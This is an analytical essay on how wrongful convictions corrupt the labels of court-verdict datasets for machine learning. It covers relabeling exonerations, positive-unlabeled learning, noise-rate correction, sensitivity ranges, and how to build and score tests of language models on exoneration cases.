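Someone linking defendants to verdicts would face the same problems, but the errors would have different consequences. A missed link leaves the label unchanged, while a false link changes the correct label of someone unconnected to the exoneration. Ibrahim and colleagues gave finding names twice the weight of avoiding wrong ones when they scored their models, which makes sense when lawyers will check each lead. Automatic relabeling should give more weight to avoiding false links.

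An index of officers could also help find convictions that have no registry entry. For example, searching for the deputy who planted drugs in Jackson County, Florida, could find the 87 defendants whom a search for individual entries would miss.

### Finding every decision and dating the label

One prosecution can produce many documents. *VerbCL* (2021) explains that each entry in CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions, is one decision by one court on one date. A docket groups one court's opinions in a case. Correcting the labels only in the trial court's docket therefore misses the appeals, where most of the readable text is.

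The archives also have gaps and errors. *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) uses only precedential opinions, which later courts have to follow, because CourtListener's collection of nonprecedential opinions was incomplete. A routine decision upholding a false conviction could easily be missing. The Caselaw Access Project offers 6.7 million cases scanned from 40,000 printed volumes, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). Human reviewers revised its citations and docket data, but the scanning introduced errors into the text, and a misspelled name can prevent a match.

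Even a complete set of court opinions in a case may end with the conviction upheld. When prosecutors dismiss the charges, no judge has to write an opinion explaining why the defendant is innocent. The registry entry may then be the only source for how the case ended.

Each label therefore needs a date. For Peter Sullivan, the record would list a conviction in 1987, a refused appeal in 2021 and a quashed conviction in 2025. Storing the court's decision, its date and the best current judgment about guilt in separate fields lets a model trained to predict decisions use the first two, and one trained to judge who committed the crime use the last.

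Without the dates, a correction can create a confusing example. If someone pairs the 2021 judgment with the label "innocent", the model receives the court's argument that Sullivan's conviction was safe, along with a correct label that nothing in the text supports.

### Choosing a new label

If the task is to predict what the court decided at the time, the original label should stay. For questions about guilt, someone has to decide what to do with it. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes the usual options for a suspect label: remove the example, keep it without a label, or give it a new one.

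Flipping the label to "innocent" makes the most use of the exoneration. In a dataset of convictions, it also supplies the only examples of innocent people. It reduces the number of errors whenever exonerated people are more likely to be innocent than guilty. But the flipped cases are an unusual selection, so a few hundred relabeled drug cases from Chicago and Houston could teach a model that drug defendants from those two cities are innocent.

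Dropping the case avoids deciding whether the person was guilty. Pickler and colleagues note that removing suspect examples can help even when some were labeled correctly, because wrong labels often hurt more than extra data helps. Dropping cases is reasonable for group exonerations that leave guilt open, such as those from the Massachusetts laboratory scandals. But dropping every exoneration would remove the clearest evidence about how false convictions happen, and a dataset of convictions would again contain only "guilty" labels.

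A probability can express how strong the evidence is. Someone might put the chance of guilt at 2% when DNA excludes the defendant and another man has confessed, and at 40% when a court has merely found that the detective tampered with witnesses in other cases. If $q$ is the assigned chance of guilt and $p$ is the model's prediction, the standard training loss is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p = q$, so training rewards the model for matching the stated uncertainty. The same method works for convictions that nobody has overturned. A death sentence could be labeled with a 96% chance of guilt instead of 100%, and a conviction that depended on a discredited officer with a much lower one.

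Someone would have to invent the probabilities, because nobody has measured how often people in each kind of exoneration are guilty. Choosing 2% rather than 5% would be guesswork. But flipping a label also assumes a number, 100% certainty that the person is innocent, and for most kinds of conviction that is harder to defend. I would still flip labels in cases with strong physical evidence, use probabilities where the evidence is mixed, and drop cases where nobody can give even a rough figure.

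### How much flipping achieves

Exoneration data work best for correcting the labels in death penalty cases, because wrongful convictions are probably most likely to be discovered there. The first column below uses the estimated 4.1% error rate for people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004. The second uses a hypothetical set of ordinary convictions with almost the same error rate.

| | Death sentences | Ordinary convictions (invented) |
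|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 7,482 | 100,000 |
| False convictions | about 307 | 4,000 |
| Known from exonerations | 117 | 100 |
| Left after flipping | about 190 | 3,900 |
| Error rate before flipping | 4.1% | 4% |
| Error rate after flipping | 2.5% | 3.9% |

If every exonerated person is innocent, flipping their labels lowers the error rate from $f$ to $f(1-d)$, where $d$ is the probability that a wrongful conviction is discovered. This probability is about 38% for the death sentences and 2.5% for the invented convictions.

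Guilty people on the list hardly change the result for death sentences. If a tenth of the 117 were guilty, the estimated false conviction share would fall to 3.7%, and about 2.4% of the labels would be wrong after flipping. Newer exonerations change the result more: the Death Penalty Information Center now lists 203 exonerations, and if all of them belonged to this group, about 104 errors would remain, or 1.4% of the labels. The true figure is higher because some of the 203 were sentenced after 2004.

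The invented example has 100 exonerations per 100,000 convictions, which is too high for ordinary convictions. The 340 exonerations and 15 million felony convictions behind Justice Scalia's error rate work out to about 2 per 100,000. With so few corrections, flipping the exonerated defendants' labels would leave the share of wrong labels practically unchanged.

Flipping can also add a misleading pattern. Suppose 4% of murder convictions and 4% of burglary convictions are false, but 20% of the false murder convictions end in exoneration, compared with 0.1% of the false burglary convictions. Among 10,000 convictions for each crime, flipping would mark about 80 people convicted of murder as innocent and probably nobody convicted of burglary. Even if every correction were right, a model trained on the corrected labels would learn that burglary convictions are almost never wrong.

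### Learning from the errors nobody has found

Most convictions without an exoneration are probably correct, but some are of innocent people whom nobody has cleared. Machine learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabeled examples. Here "positive" means innocent, and "unlabeled" means the conviction still stands. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) points out that ecologists have the same difficulty with records of species sightings, since a place without a sighting may still have the species.

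If $x$ is the description of a case and every case is a conviction, then

$$P(\text{exonerated} \mid x) = e(x) \times P(\text{innocent} \mid x)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the discovery probability, which may now differ from case to case. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives the general formula, which assumes that every labeled example is positive. For convictions, this means no guilty person is ever exonerated. The assumption matters most where discovery is rare. In the burglary example, only 4 in 100,000 convictions end in the exoneration of an innocent person, so mistakenly clearing four guilty people among the same 100,000 would double the apparent error rate.

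If $e$ is the same for every case, the method is a single division. For example, if 0.4% of convictions end in exoneration and $e$ is 10%, the false conviction share is 0.4% / 10% = 4%. Even without knowing $e$, one could rank cases correctly by their chance of innocence, because a constant $e$ scales all the probabilities by the same factor.

However, estimating $e$ from the same data is risky. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) describes one common method, which averages the predicted chance of a label over the examples that have one. This works if the description of each example clearly shows whether it is positive. Suppose instead that guilty and innocent people's cases read exactly alike, 4% of convicted people are innocent, and $e$ is 10%. The model predicts a 0.4% chance of exoneration for everyone, so the method estimates $e$ as 0.4%. Dividing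 the predicted chance by this estimate gives a 100% chance that each convicted person is innocent.

A constant $e$ is also implausible for convictions. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, observe that labeled examples may be easier to obtain or more obviously positive than others. Exonerations tend to be both, since they often involve long prison sentences, surviving evidence and a lawyer willing to take the case.

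In the murder and burglary example, both kinds of conviction have a 4% error rate, but the exoneration rates are 0.8% for murder and 0.004% for burglary, so murder convictions look 200 times as error-prone. Dividing both exoneration rates by the average $e$ of about 10% gives a false conviction share of about 8% for murder and 0.04% for burglary, which is still a ratio of 200.

If someone knew the discovery probability $e$ for each kind of case, they could use it to weight the exonerations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PUe* that an example with discovery probability $e$ stands for $1/e$ positive examples. A murder exoneration would count as 5 false convictions and a burglary exoneration as 1,000. If 400 of 10,000 burglary convictions were false, the most likely outcome would be no exonerations, which would give an estimate of zero false convictions. A single exoneration would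 give an estimate of 1,000.

Wang and colleagues warn that the bias can become large when an estimate of $e$ is wrongly close to zero. Their method, which estimates $e$ with a neural network and adjusts the weights, raised accuracy on images of handwritten digits from 85–90% to 92–95%. On data from an Alzheimer's study, accuracy rose by less than 2 percentage points. The method cannot produce reliable weights for crimes with hardly any exonerations.

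### Separating innocence from discovery

More exoneration data won't solve the problem when nobody knows how $e$ varies. Weng and Engelhard show that the data determine only the product of $e$ and the chance of innocence. A conviction without an exoneration may stand because the person is guilty or because nobody discovered the error. A model that doubles every chance of innocence and halves every $e$ fits the data equally well, and so does one that swaps the two quantities.

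They showed this with 4,000 simulated patients, some of whom had a condition that doctors had not yet diagnosed. Some features determined who would have the condition, and others determined how soon doctors diagnosed it. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ignores the missing diagnoses | 0.81 |
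| Estimates both probabilities from all the features | 0.57 |
| Estimates both, knowing which features affect diagnosis | 0.90 |
| Trained on the true answers | 0.90 |

The correction worked perfectly with the right outside knowledge, but without it the results were worse than with no correction. The unrestricted model's average scores also varied widely, from 0.24 to 0.90 across 13 simulated settings.

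For convictions, the equivalent knowledge would be a list of features that affect whether an error is discovered. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, likewise let the chance of a label depend on only some of an example's attributes. Sentence length, stored DNA and a local conviction integrity unit are obvious candidates for the list. The type of evidence belongs on it too, because it determines whether a DNA test could reveal the error. But the type of evidence also affects how likely the defendant is to be innocent, which makes the probability of innocence hard to separate from the probability of discovery.

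Conviction integrity units may offer the best opportunity to measure differences in discovery. A unit founded in 2019 could not have caused a false conviction in 1995, so comparing similar old convictions in counties with and without units could show how much the units increase the discovery of false convictions. However, counties with a history of misconduct may be more likely to create a unit. The comparison would also give only the ratio between the two discovery probabilities, so researchers would still need an outside estimate of one of them.

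Weng and Engelhard also consider methods that use the time until a diagnosis. If researchers follow patients for long enough, new diagnoses eventually stop, and the remaining patients can be treated as healthy. Registries record the dates of convictions and exonerations, but the reasoning fails for ordinary crimes. Exonerations for a group of old burglaries may stop because everyone has served their sentence and nobody is investigating their cases anymore. The method would then estimate how many people will ever be exonerated and count other innocent people as guilty.

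### Correcting for known error rates

Another approach uses the courts' error rates to adjust the training. These rates are $a$, the share of innocent defendants whom the courts convict, and $b$, the share of guilty defendants whom they acquit. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to use such rates.

In forward correction, the model predicts the chance of guilt, and the straight-line formula given earlier converts this into a chance of conviction, which is then compared with the verdict. The model can therefore predict a chance of guilt near one half in cases where courts usually convict.

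Backward correction changes the weight of each label instead. The invented table of 1,000 defendants has $a$ = 34% and $b$ = 10%. At those rates, a conviction counts as 1.18 guilty examples minus 0.18 innocent ones, and an acquittal counts as 1.61 innocent examples minus 0.61 guilty ones. These weights give the right answer on average, but Feng and colleagues left the method out of their main analysis because negative weights can make training collapse.

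Neither method can estimate the error rates by itself. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes that noisy labels aren't enough to determine the noise rates without further assumptions. For $a$, the only available estimate is Spencer's fragile 25%. The dataset must also include acquittals. If it contains only convictions, the corrected loss is lowest when the model assigns everyone a 100% probability of guilt.

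Even knowing the rates exactly may not be enough. Feng and colleagues gave forward correction the true noise rates in experiments on standard image collections. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell to the level of a model with no correction. Large networks can memorize individual examples, and the corrected loss for a single convicted defendant is still lowest when the network predicts a 100% chance of guilt. Stopping training early would help, but choosing when to stop requires reliably labeled cases.

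Case-dependent noise causes a more basic failure, because a single pair of rates can't describe it. Take the earlier invented example of drug cases, in which officers planted some of the evidence, and burglaries with disputed identifications. With 1,000 defendants of each kind, the combined rates are $a$ = 76% and $b$ = 12%. Correcting the labels with those rates gives:

| | Drug cases | Burglaries |
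|---|---|---|
| Share convicted | 97% | 74% |
| True share guilty | 70% | 90% |
| Corrected estimate from the formula | 179% | −19% |
| Closest possible prediction | 100% | 0% |

Although the combined rates are correct averages, the model's estimates make every drug defendant guilty and every burglary defendant innocent. Separate rates for each crime would fix this example, but they would have to be extremely accurate. For drug cases, the true $a$ is 95%, and using 96% instead would lower the estimated share of guilty defendants from 70% to 55%.

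*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports a similar weakness with medical images, where methods that estimate noise rates perform much worse when the label errors depend on the image than when they are random.

### Flagging suspect labels

Developers can search for individual labels that look wrong instead of estimating rates. Confident learning, a widely used method, trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If a case is labeled "guilty" but the model assigns a high probability to "not guilty", the method flags the case.

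Confident learning can work well on images. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that the method estimated that 4.1% of the labels in one collection were wrong, when the true figure was 5.2%. In another collection, it estimated 34.7% when the true figure was 41.3%. In a third, about a quarter of the labels it flagged as wrong were in fact correct.

Results on images may not carry over to verdicts. Pickler and colleagues found that no detection method was best in all their tests. They also gave each method the number of labels to flag and assumed that the flagged labels would then be corrected perfectly. Neither is possible with verdicts. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites research showing that performance depends heavily on the type of noise and on how unevenly the labels are distributed. Court data are very uneven,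 since nearly every case ends in conviction.

The planted-drug example shows how correcting labels with a model could add errors. Of 1,000 defendants, the courts convict 285 innocent people and acquit 15 innocent and 14 guilty ones. A model trained on these verdicts predicts a conviction in every case, so it flags the 29 acquittals and none of the 285 false convictions. Flipping the flagged labels would correct 14 and make 15 correct ones wrong, raising the number of errors from 299 to 300.

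In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) report systematic label errors in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, but the rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. They argue that a model can learn such errors and become confident in the wrong labels, so they reviewed the entire collection. A similar review of court judgments couldn't reveal which convictions are false.

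Automatic flags are still useful for clerical mistakes. If a case is listed as "convicted" in a database but "acquitted" in the judgment, a reader can quickly confirm the error. Flags could also help an innocence organization choose which files to read first, as long as nobody changes a label because of the flag alone.

### Reporting results over a range of errors

When nobody can identify the remaining errors, a researcher can still report how much they might matter. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) develops a way to do this for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. These tools learn from arrests because nobody has a record of every offense. Arrest is an imperfect substitute, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also points out.

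Fogliato and colleagues call people who reoffend without being arrested "hidden recidivists". They assume that these people make up a share $\alpha$ of a group, but make no assumption about who they are. They then calculate the best and worst results across all possible choices of hidden recidivists, and repeat this for different values of $\alpha$. To keep the main analysis simple, they assume that there are no false arrests and that only the labels of white defendants contain errors.

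They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial risk score, using data from Broward County, Florida. Its AUC for white defendants was about 0.69 when measured against arrests. If 5% of these defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the AUC for actual reoffending could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. At 12%, it could be anywhere from 0.51, which is nearly useless, to 0.84, which is good.

Conclusions about fairness were even more sensitive. COMPAS appeared well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. With $\alpha$ at 4%, calibration failed for some choices of hidden recidivists, and at about 7% it failed for every choice. In a second calibration test, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to change the result if they all scored 8 out of 10. It took 30 when the researchers limited how many could share one score.

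Estimating $\alpha$ from the data would have been less informative. Fogliato and colleagues tried two standard estimators that assume constant noise. One estimated that 12% to 18% of white reoffenders escaped arrest, depending on the model, and the other estimated 54% or 55%. The researchers attribute such results to unrealistic assumptions and poor models.

The same approach works for verdicts if the assumed errors are false convictions. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 convictions and 200 acquittals. It predicts "guilty" for 950 of the convicted and 40 of the acquitted, so it agrees with 92.5% of the verdicts. If all the acquitted people are innocent, its possible results on the question of guilt are:

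| Assumed false conviction share | Correct about guilt | Innocent people predicted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.5% | 20% |
| 1% | 91.7% to 93.3% | 19% to 24% |
| 4% | 89.2% to 95.8% | 17% to 33% |
| 10% | 84.2% to 92.5% | 30% to 47% |

The model does best if as many of the false convictions as possible are among the 50 it rejected, and worst if all of them are among the 950 it accepted. If 4% of the convictions are false, the model's accuracy changes by only a few percentage points, but the share of innocent people it calls guilty could be anywhere from one in six to one in three. Wrongful acquittals would widen these ranges.

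Fogliato and colleagues consider their extreme cases overly conservative, because hidden recidivists are probably spread across the range of scores. The worst case is more plausible for verdicts, because a model trained on convictions will tend to predict guilt from the same planted evidence and mistaken testimony that persuaded the courts. Most false convictions could therefore well be among the cases the model classifies as guilty.

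Separate ranges for the false conviction share of each crime would be more informative than one range for the whole dataset. A researcher might try 2% to 6% for death sentences and a wider range for burglaries, for which no direct estimate exists. If one model beats another across the whole range, the unknown errors don't affect the comparison. If the order changes at 3%, the verdicts alone can't show which model is better at recognizing guilt.

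## Testing a model on exoneration cases

Exonerations are too rare to correct the labels in a large training set, but a test needs far fewer cases. Someone could give a model the documents from a few hundred convictions, half of which later ended in exoneration, and ask how likely each defendant is to have committed the crime. A model that predicts verdicts and a model that reports the truth should often give different answers in these cases. With 200 cases, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a useful model from random guessing.

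### Which documents to use

The model should see only documents that existed before the new evidence appeared. In Peter Sullivan's case, that allows the 2021 decision refusing him permission to appeal but rules out the 2025 judgment that quashed his conviction. It also rules out the Registry's case summaries, because their writers knew how each case ended. Legal databases can also reveal the outcome, since they often add a note to an old opinion when a later court overturns it.

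If the exonerated group contains late appeals and the comparison group contains first appeals, a model can also separate them by the stage of the case, without using the evidence. Few prisoners are still challenging their convictions after 20 years, and those who are may have better reasons than most. The documents for both groups should therefore be of the same kind and written about equally long after the conviction.

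In some cases, no reader could tell from these documents that the conviction was false, because officials had withheld the evidence that pointed to innocence. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model reads badly. Giving experienced defense lawyers the same test would show how much a careful person can learn from the documents.

### Choosing the comparison cases

The test should pair each exoneration with at least one similar conviction that has stood. The two cases should have the same crime, state and decade and sentences of similar length, and both defendants should have gone to trial or both pleaded guilty. Otherwise a model could score well by recognizing places where exonerations are common. Cook County alone has had about 440, according to Chicago Justice Project's *The Conviction Integrity Unit Under Eileen O'Neill Burke*.

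It is less clear whether the two cases should also rest on the same kind of evidence. If both depend on a single eyewitness, the general risk of relying on one eyewitness can't distinguish them, so the model has to find something wrong with the particular identification. If the evidence can differ, a model could do well just by checking for risky kinds of evidence. Running the test both ways would show which of these the model can do.

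Some of the comparison convictions will also be false, because a conviction can stand for years without anyone examining it properly. In Pennsylvania, a lawyer appointed to help a convicted person challenge the verdict can instead tell the court that the challenge has no merit. *With a Chance at Freedom, They Faced an Unexpected Obstacle* (Melamed and Purcell, 2026) reports that some appointed lawyers in Philadelphia did little to examine their clients' claims and rejected claims that later proved legitimate. One lawyer had filed more than 100 of these "no-merit" letters.

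A change of prosecutor can also affect which convictions stand. Under Cook County's new head prosecutor, Eileen O'Neill Burke, the conviction integrity unit has signaled that it is unlikely to support overturning a conviction without definitive evidence such as DNA. Some convictions that the unit might once have helped overturn will now stay in the comparison group. Bolts' *Exonerations Grind to a Halt Under Chicago's New Prosecutor* describes a 2019 ruling against Kevin Jackson, imprisoned for a 2001 murder, in which a dissenting appeal judge wrote that the case had "all the hallmarks" of a wrongful conviction. Anyone who drew up a comparison group that year could have counted Jackson's conviction as correct.

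Virginia's DNA tests of stored evidence could allow an unusually fair comparison between people whose results supported a claim of wrongful conviction and people whose results strengthened the case against them. Only someone with access to the unreleased names could make this comparison.

### Names and famous cases

Whoever prepares the documents should remove the names of defendants, victims, witnesses and officers. An officer's name can be good evidence, as it is for Sergeant Watts in Chicago, but a model trained on accounts of the later scandal would be using information the court did not have.

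Dialect can still signal a defendant's race after names are removed. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) asked language models to convict or acquit someone based on a single statement, written in either African American English or Standard American English. The models convicted speakers of African American English more often. Transcripts and confessions contain the same cues, but deleting the defendant's words would also delete evidence. A better approach is to rewrite the quotations in the other dialect and check whether the model's answer changes.

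A model can also recognize a famous case without any names. If it reads that two intellectually disabled half-brothers confessed to murdering an 11-year-old girl in North Carolina in 1983, it will probably recall Henry McCollum and Leon Brown, and that courts cleared them. There are several ways to check for this:

- Ask the model who the defendant is, and report the cases it recognizes separately.
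- Give it only the crime, the state and the year, and ask how the case ended. If it does as well as it did with the full documents, its answers probably don't depend on the evidence.
- Compare its scores on widely reported cases with its scores on obscure ones.

A model may still have learned something about a case it cannot identify. The safest test uses exonerations that happened after the model's training data ends, with web access switched off. There won't be many of these, and the training data may still include arguments for the prisoner's innocence, because journalists and campaigners often make them years before a court agrees.

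### Scoring when both groups contain mistakes

Some exonerated people are guilty, and some people in the comparison group are innocent. Let $g$ be the first share and $u$ the second. Suppose the model flags a share $s$ of innocent people's convictions as doubtful and a share $r$ of guilty people's. If it treats the mislabeled people like anyone else who is innocent or guilty, the difference between the flagging rates in the two groups will be

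$$(1 - g - u)(s - r)$$

In an invented example with $s$ = 60%, $r$ = 10%, $g$ = 10% and $u$ = 4%, the model flags 55% of the exonerated group and 12% of the comparison group. Because some cases in each group are mislabeled, the measured difference is 43 points instead of the real 50, which makes a good model look worse than it is.

The model may not treat the mislabeled people like the others, though. In a test with 100 people in each group, it flags 55 exonerated people and 12 in the comparison group. Ten of the exonerated people are guilty and four of the comparison group are innocent, but nobody knows which ones. The possible results are:

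| | Labels taken as correct | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged | 55% | 63% | 48% |
| Guilty people flagged | 12% | 8% | 21% |

In the best case, the model flagged all four innocent people in the comparison group and none of the ten guilty exonerated people. In the worst case, it did the reverse.

Something close to the worst case is plausible for the comparison group. An innocent person whose conviction has stood may look guiltier on paper than one whom a court has cleared, which could be why nobody has taken up the case. Close matching can also raise $u$ well above 4%. If a detective fabricated evidence in one case, another conviction from the same detective and year matches it closely but may well be wrongful too.

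It would help to report the strongest exonerations separately, such as those where DNA excluded the defendant and matched someone else. That reduces $g$ but also narrows the test to crimes that leave DNA. Either way, the test contains only errors that someone discovered, so a good score on murder cases would reveal little about false burglary convictions, which are much less likely to be discovered.

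### The UCLA murder cases

Students at the University of California, Los Angeles worked on a similar problem with the Innocence Center, a San Diego organization that works to free innocent prisoners. They used 70 murder cases that ended in exoneration and 70 other murder cases, from 39 states. For each case they took the court opinion closest in time to the conviction, which is sensible because an early opinion is less likely to mention the evidence that later cleared the person.

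A classifier that separates these two groups has not necessarily recognized innocence. It might have learned any of the following:

- **When and where the case was decided.** Legal language changes over time and differs between courts. With 140 cases from 39 states, there are fewer than four per state on average, which is too few to check whether a pattern holds within a state.
- **What the appeal was about.** Someone who admits a killing may appeal over the sentence or claim self-defense, while someone who denies it may attack the identification. A classifier could learn to spot the denial, but that would not help it tell true denials from false ones.
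- **What made the error discoverable.** An opinion that mentions blood or semen samples describes a case in which DNA testing might later be possible.
- **Chance.** Suppose 5,000 different words each appear in exactly ten of the 140 opinions. Even if the words had nothing to do with innocence, about seven of them would appear only in exonerated cases or only in the others.

The small number of cases also makes any accuracy figure imprecise. If a classifier got 70% right when tested on all 140 cases, the true figure could be from about 62% to 78%. If the students held back only 28 cases for testing, the range would be about 53% to 87%, which includes results barely better than guessing. The students could also train a second classifier on only the year, state, court and length of the opinion. If it did as well as the first, the opinion's text would have added nothing to the first classifier's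 accuracy.

Earlier work on California Innocence Project files had other aims. *Analysis of Legal Documents via Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2021), also from UCLA, grouped case files by topic. The method approximates a large table of word counts by multiplying two smaller tables, one describing the topics and the other recording how much of each topic a document contains. One goal was to understand why the organization pursued some cases and not others. A model that learned this would predict the lawyers' choices, which depend on surviving evidence and available staff as well as on innocence. *Guided Semi-Supervised Non-negative Matrix Factorization on Legal Documents* (2022) sorted 203 appellate opening briefs by type of crime, which helps organize files but does not test whether anyone was innocent.

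### Planted errors in Chinese judgments

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about who is innocent by creating the errors themselves. *AR-BENCH* takes real Chinese judgments and alters some of them so that the charge, the prison term or the fine is wrong. A model must detect any error in a judgment, identify its type and correct it.

In one example, the defendant took a deposit for land he had no right to sell and borrowed money against someone else's property. The court convicted him of contract fraud, sentenced him to three and a half years in prison, and fined him 5,000 yuan. The altered version keeps the description of what he did but changes the conviction to ordinary fraud, the sentence to three years and nine months, and the fine to 80,000 yuan.

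The best models were about 92% accurate at deciding whether a judgment contained an error. GPT-5.1 reached 86%, and a small model specialized in law reached only 26%. Correcting the errors was harder, and the best accuracy was 74%. These models are from 2025, so current ones can probably do better.

*AR-BENCH* instructs the model to call a judgment wrong only if it explicitly conflicts with the stated facts or the law, so a false finding of fact alone does not count as an error. For example, a drug conviction based on planted evidence contains no such conflict if the sentence is lawful, and the correct answer on the benchmark is "no error".

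The results suggest that the models rely heavily on finding contradictions. Qwen3-Max scored 91.8% when given the facts and the altered judgment. Adding the court's original reasoning, which contradicted the altered judgment, raised the score to 97.1%. With altered reasoning instead, it scored 94.6%. Checking for contradictions is useful for reviewing sentences, but a judgment against an innocent person may be consistent. The benchmark also treats the unaltered judgments as correct, so a model that correctly flagged a mistake in one of them would lose points.

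A test's designers could plant factual errors by inventing a whole case file and hiding, for example, a laboratory report that clears the defendant. The true answer would then be certain, but the test would contain only the kinds of false conviction they had thought of, and the invented witnesses might lie more obviously than real ones.

### Innocent people who were not convicted

Comparing near misses with false convictions could help show whether a model is judging guilt or predicting verdicts. Gould and colleagues collected both kinds of case. The defendants in both groups were innocent, but those in the near misses were not convicted. A model that recognizes innocence should give both groups a low chance of guilt. If it rates the convicted group as much more likely to be guilty, it may be predicting verdicts, although the evidence against the two groups may also have differed.

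The documents would be harder to match, because someone released before trial has no conviction to appeal and so usually no appeal opinion. A fair comparison would have to use police reports or charging documents for both groups, again from before the evidence of innocence emerged. The South Korean acquittals that Jeong and Lee used to test OBJECTION are easier to obtain, but they are not a substitute because some of those defendants may be guilty.

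### Tests of language models so far

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how language models judge real exoneration files under these conditions. The closest experiments use mock trials, where nobody can say whether the verdict is factually correct.

*LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found that language models gave guilty verdicts 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. That lower rate would help the models on exonerations, but it would also lead them to clear more guilty people, so a test needs both exonerees and guilty defendants. Harrington and Stillwell, in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini mock trials involving redacted confessions and found that the models repeatedly failed to reproduce how real jurors interpreted the evidence. This is a reason not to use those models to predict juries, but it doesn't count against using them to detect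 false convictions, because juries convicted many of the people who were later exonerated.

### How innocence organizations use AI

Innocence organizations mostly use language models to find information in case files. ABA Journal's *California Innocence Project harnesses generative AI for work to free wrongfully convicted* describes how Michael Semanchik, then the California Innocence Project's managing attorney, used CoCounsel, a legal assistant built on GPT-4, in 2023. He used it to search documents from several ongoing cases for inconsistencies in witness statements. A lawyer can check a reported inconsistency by reading the two statements, so the model doesn't have to be right about innocence to be useful.

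The group screened 800 to 1,000 cases a year, investigated about 150 and litigated up to 60. Semanchik hoped that AI would eventually pick out the strongest cases, but he said it could not yet judge new evidence when a case first arrived. He now runs the Innocence Center. In *How Legal Technology is Changing the Path to Exoneration*, a page from Clio, which sells legal software, he says AI can go through ten boxes of documents in minutes and point to a single eyewitness identification that someone should check. He gives no figures for how often such suggestions are right.

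Researchers in New Orleans have continued extracting officers' names and roles from exoneration files. HRDAG's *Tech Note* (2024) examines how cheaper models that can read longer documents change the process. The Innocence Project has taken advice on adopting AI from Lilly Chen, a technology entrepreneur whom the Innocence Network lists as a conference speaker.

Prosecutors' review units have a similar backlog. *How AI Could Help Wrongful Conviction Review Cases* (Ikeh, 2025) reports that the Los Angeles unit had received 2,262 requests by January 2024 and denied 1,743 of them. The unit has exonerated 16 people since 2015. Ikeh, who worked there as a law clerk, proposes an AI assistant called MARTHA. The tool, still a concept in 2025, would summarize files, flag inconsistencies and draft recommendations or denial letters for a prosecutor to review.

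Drafting denials is riskier than searching for contradictions. If the model wrongly flags a case, a lawyer wastes some time and finds the mistake, but a busy prosecutor may sign a denial that the model wrongly recommended, and the case will then look like one more correct conviction. Training the model on past denials would increase this risk, because some of the denied requests may have come from innocent people.

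### How many flagged convictions would be false

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model screens 10,000 convictions, of which 4%, or 400, are false. As in the earlier example, it flags 60% of the false convictions and 10% of the correct ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False convictions | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Correct convictions | 960 | 8,640 | 9,600 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

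Only 240 of the 1,200 flagged convictions, or 20%, are false. If the same model were tested on equal numbers of innocent and guilty people, 86% of the people it flagged would be innocent. The model screens equally well in both settings, but here correct convictions outnumber false ones by 24 to 1.

If $f$ is the false conviction share, the share of flagged convictions that are false is

$$\frac{fs}{fs + (1-f)r}$$

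With $f$ at 1%, the share of flagged convictions that are false drops to about 6%. Reducing the share of correct convictions that the model flags from 10% to 1% helps far more than catching extra false ones. With $f$ at 4%, that reduction raises the false share of flagged convictions from 20% to 71%. Because the test labels are also in doubt, this share would be anywhere from 9% to 26% across the best and worst cases from the scoring example.

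Changing all 1,200 flagged labels to "innocent" would correct 240 and make 960 correct ones wrong, so the number of errors would rise from 400 to 1,120. The same list could be valuable to an innocence organization, whose lawyers would find about one false conviction in every five files instead of one in 25, if they could recognize them. But at 1,000 cases a year, they would need more than a year to screen the list, and it would not include the 160 innocent people the model missed.
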